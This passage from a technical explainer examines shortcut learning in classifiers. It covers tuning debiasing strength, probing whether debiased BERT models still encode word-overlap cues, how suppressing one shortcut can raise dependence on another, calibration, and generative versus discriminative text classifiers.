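| 0% | 80.7 | 79.8 | 80.9 | 73.3 | 67.7 |
| 10% | 64.5 | 75.9 | 77.2 | 78.2 | 76.8 |
| 20% | 41.0 | 75.9 | 78.2 | 80.2 | 77.1 |

With clean labels, the text predicts the topic well, the ordinary model relies little on the inserted words, and a strong penalty only lowers accuracy. With noisy labels, the same penalty doubles accuracy. The sweep used one random seed, so differences of one or two points mean little.

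### A procedure for the sweep

The following procedure separates the choice of strength from the final test.

1. Before training, decide how much in-distribution accuracy the application can lose. If a share m of the inputs in use resembles the training data and the rest resembles the challenge set, debiasing raises overall accuracy only if the gain on the challenge set exceeds the in-distribution loss multiplied by m / (1 − m). At m = 0.9, each lost point must buy more than nine points on the challenge set.
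2. Prepare an ordinary validation set, a balanced challenge set for tuning, and a second challenge set with a different kind of shift. Leave the second one unused until the end.
3. Train at five or more strengths, from zero to a value that is clearly too strong, with the same three to five random seeds at each. Adjust weight decay and training length for each method too.
4. Plot both scores against the strength, with the spread between seeds.
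5. Discard the strengths that lose more than the limit from step 1. Choose the best of the rest on the tuning challenge set, and prefer the weaker setting if two differ by less than the spread.
6. Test the chosen model and the ordinary one on the second challenge set, once.

In relation extraction, for instance, a trainer could tune on sentences with swapped names and save unedited sentences with misleading names for a final test. Korakakis and colleagues found that nine methods gained at least ten points on the challenge sets but at most 1.6 on stress tests for other weaknesses, which shows why the final test matters.

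The plot can also show over-correction. As the strength grows, the score on a balanced challenge set rises and then falls, but on a reversed set it would keep rising.

Choosing λ by a single accuracy figure may still lead to a model that depends heavily on the shortcut. Grunenwald and colleagues inserted actors' names into film reviews and found that λ = 10 gave the highest accuracy over all test conditions combined, 74.5%, compared with 73.9% for ordinary training and 70.4% for λ = 100. But inserting a misleading name still lowered accuracy by 14.6 points at λ = 10, compared with 18.6 for ordinary training and 4.9 at λ = 100. Reporting this drop alongside accuracy shows how much the model still depends on the shortcut at each setting.

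### Is the cue still in the network?

A better challenge-set score shows that the predictions have changed, but the network may still represent the shortcut internally. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, examined this with *probes*, small classifiers that predict a property of the input from a frozen network's internal representation. The properties included whether every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise and whether the hypothesis contains a negation word. Half of the examples had the property being probed, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

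They used *compression* to measure how easily a linear probe could read the property. Compression is the number of bits needed to transmit the yes-or-no answers without the representation, divided by the number needed with it. A compression of 3.2 means about 0.31 bits per example instead of 1, and 4.8 means about 0.21. The table gives results for BERT trained on MNLI, averaged over five seeds. The last column is accuracy on the HANS examples where the words overlap but the premise does not entail the hypothesis.

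| Training | Compression for word overlap | HANS, not entailed |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary training | 3.2 | 38.9 |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 53.2 |
| PoE, overlap features | 4.0 | 65.3 |
| DFL, overlap features | 4.0 | 67.4 |
| DFL, TinyBERT as bias-only model | 4.8 | 75.3 |

Every debiased model made better predictions on HANS, but the overlap cue was easier to extract from every one of them. Raising γ from 1 to 4 in debiased focal loss also made the cue easier to extract.

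The pattern is less regular across datasets. On SNLI, the overlap cue was harder to read after confidence regularisation than after ordinary training (4.2 against 4.6). Mendelson and Belinkov also correlated each model's gain on the challenge set with its gain in compression. Six of the seven correlations are positive, but each rests on only six to eight models, and none would be significant at the 5% level on its own. The evidence therefore does not show that stronger debiasing always makes a bias easier to read, but it strongly supports the claim that these methods do not erase the bias.

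A classifier may not use a cue that can be read from its internal representations. A network that has learned to discount word overlap between premise and hypothesis must still detect the overlap, and one that over-corrects needs a particularly clear signal because it predicts the opposite of what the shortcut suggests. Editing the input, for example by removing the cue, and measuring how the prediction changes is a better test of whether the classifier uses it.

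The result matters most when someone reuses the network. A new final layer could easily pick up the shortcut again if it is trained on biased data. The success of methods that retrain only the final layer suggests that training it on balanced data could let it ignore the shortcut.

### When one shortcut replaces another

Training against one shortcut can increase a model's dependence on another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) studied this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* using UrbanCars, a dataset in which the background matches the car's type in 95% of training images, as does a nearby object. Both cues are misleading in only 0.25% of the images. The table gives in-distribution accuracy and the points lost when one or both cues are misleading.

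| Training | Shortcut labels in training | In-distribution accuracy | Loss, background misleads | Loss, object misleads | Loss, both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 97.6 | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0 | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7 | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6 | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Just Train Twice, first network trained for 1 epoch | None | 95.9 | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
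| Just Train Twice, first network trained for 2 epochs | None | 94.6 | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |

With labels for the background alone, Group DRO reduced the network's dependence on the background but more than doubled its dependence on the object. Worst-group accuracy would not show this, because accuracy on images where both cues mislead rose from 28.4% to 39.5%. When the network can no longer lower its loss through the background, it probably relies on the next-easiest cue, the object, which still matches the label in 95% of the images.

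Training the first network for one extra epoch changed which shortcut Just Train Twice mainly targeted, because that network learns the two shortcuts at different times. After one epoch, its predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. The list of errors therefore mostly targets the background after one epoch and the object after two.

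Li and colleagues propose Last Layer Ensemble, a method that requires knowing which kinds of shortcut exist but doesn't require labels for each image. It edits the training images by swapping backgrounds or objects and trains a separate final layer on each kind of edit. Another classifier estimates which kind of edit a test image resembles and weights the layers' outputs accordingly. On UrbanCars, its in-distribution accuracy was 96.7%, which fell by 2.1 points when the background was misleading, 2.7 when the object was, and 5.9 when both were.

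Their evidence from ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, is weaker. Many training images of cartons carry a watermark, and adding one to the test images raised an ordinary network's accuracy on cartons by 30 points. Training on images with altered textures reduced the dependence on texture but increased the watermark effect to 36 points. The class has only 50 validation images, so the six-point increase is a difference of three images.

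The problem grows with more shortcuts. Shrestha and colleagues built a set of digit images with seven misleading cues, each of which matched the digit in 70% of the training images. Weighting by inverse group size, using labels for the distracting shapes, reduced the accuracy gap for the shapes from 30.0 to 4.4 points. However, the gap for background colour grew from 31.2 to 33.8 points, and accuracy on unbiased data fell from 42.0% to 21.5%. Learning from Failure, which uses no shortcut labels and had done badly on CelebA, was the best method here, with 56.6% accuracy.

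These results suggest measuring the classifier's dependence on every suspected shortcut before and after debiasing, including shortcuts the method did not target.

### Good calibration does not rule out a shortcut

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. The ideal in-distribution classifier in the two-cue example is perfectly calibrated on ordinary data, although it always follows the shortcut. Its confidence and accuracy are both 97.3% when the cues agree and 69.2% when they disagree. On a balanced challenge set, its confidence stays the same but its accuracy falls to 80% when the cues agree and 20% when they disagree, so the average gap between confidence and accuracy is 33 points.

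Bihani and Rayz (2024), in *The Reliability Paradox*, looked for this effect in five language models on eight text classification tasks. They counted a prediction as shortcut-based if any of the three words that influenced it most was among the top 5% of words associated with the predicted label. On AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was one point for all five models, but 92% to 97% of predictions counted as shortcut-based.

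The measure exaggerates the problem because it counts "awesome" as a shortcut for positive sentiment and "President" as one for world news. The broader claim that better-calibrated models rely more on shortcuts also has exceptions. On a question-classification task, BERT had both the highest share of shortcut-based predictions (97.4%) and by far the worst calibration. Some of the calibration figures also look wrong. On two-label film reviews, DeBERTa's reported calibration gap is 47 points at an F1 of about 95%. A two-label model is never less than 50% confident in its chosen label, so the gap should be at most about 45 points.

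Confidence regularisation and focal loss both improve calibration, but anyone who takes that as a sign of less bias should also measure calibration on a balanced challenge set.

### Newer and larger models

Larger models tend to depend less on some shortcuts, but size alone has not removed the problem. In the watermark tests of Li and colleagues, ResNet-50 lost 26.7 points of ImageNet accuracy when every test image carried a watermark. The largest CLIP model tested, trained on two billion captioned images, lost only 3.6 points. Yet the watermark still raised its accuracy on cartons by 16 points, probably because its training images of cartons also carried watermarks. A more capable network can also pick up a cue that a simpler one misses. When Shrestha and colleagues gave their digit classifier access to position, the accuracy gap for digits in unusual positions rose from 2–9 points to 11–26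 points, depending on the method.

Some researchers have hoped that *generative* text classifiers would avoid shortcuts. An ordinary (discriminative) classifier learns the probability of each label given the text. A generative one learns the probability of the text given each label and chooses the label that makes the text most probable. *Generative vs Discriminative?* (Kasa, Raavi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on artificial data, film reviews and CivilComments.

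A language model rewrote positive film reviews in Generation Z slang and negative ones in Shakespearean English, with varying consistency. When the style matched the sentiment 90% of the time, BERT and a generative classifier built on GPT-2 were both about 90% accurate overall. In the worst group, BERT's accuracy was about 27% and the generative classifier's was close to zero.

The next table gives worst-group accuracy on CivilComments. The third row is a GPT-2 model that reads the comment and then predicts a label as the next word, roughly as a chatbot does when asked to classify a text. The models in the first three sizes had no pretraining.

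| Classifier | 3 million parameters | 30 million | 120 million | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, discriminative | 38.1 | 43.3 | 42.2 | 44.8 |
| GPT-2, generative | 0.0 | 27.1 | 36.7 | 32.8 |
| GPT-2, label as next word | 3.8 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 40.6 |

The generative classifier did worst at every size. Increasing the size from 30 to 120 million parameters barely helped the other two, and pretraining lowered the score of the third. All of these models had overall accuracy between 88% and 93%. These are single runs, so only the large differences are reliable.

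It is less clear that the generative approach itself causes the weakness. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, both kinds of classifier learn the same probabilities for each label and so use the shortcut equally. Kasa and colleagues base their causal claim on small networks of nearly equal size, trained on artificial data. Their generative network describes each feature with a single bell curve, but the shortcut feature has two peaks within each class, one for aligned and one for conflicting examples. This mismatch could explain much of the failure. The text models have at most about 137 million parameters, far fewer than current large language models.

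Invariant training, which Grunenwald and colleagues tested, is a different remedy that needs at least two sources of training data in which the shortcut differs in strength. If the strength is the same in both, the penalty cannot detect the shortcut. On the biographies in which gender misleads at test time, invariant training raised average accuracy by 44 points, to 72.3%, for pairs of similar professions and by 27 points, to 85.3%, for dissimilar ones. For attorneys and paralegals, the hardest pair, accuracy reached only 47.1%, still below chance.

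The paper's results conflict for one type of shortcut, in which the inserted cue reflects a hidden factor that also influences the label. In the main experiments, invariant training beat ordinary training on reversed data for all three datasets, by 7 to 46 points. In the search for λ, ordinary training did better at every penalty strength, on all three datasets and at every level of label noise. The search averaged over several shortcut strengths, so weaker shortcuts may explain the difference, but the paper describes the penalty as consistently better in both sets of experiments. All of these experiments used a frozen language model with only 66 million parameters, so they are weak evidence about larger, fine-tuned models.
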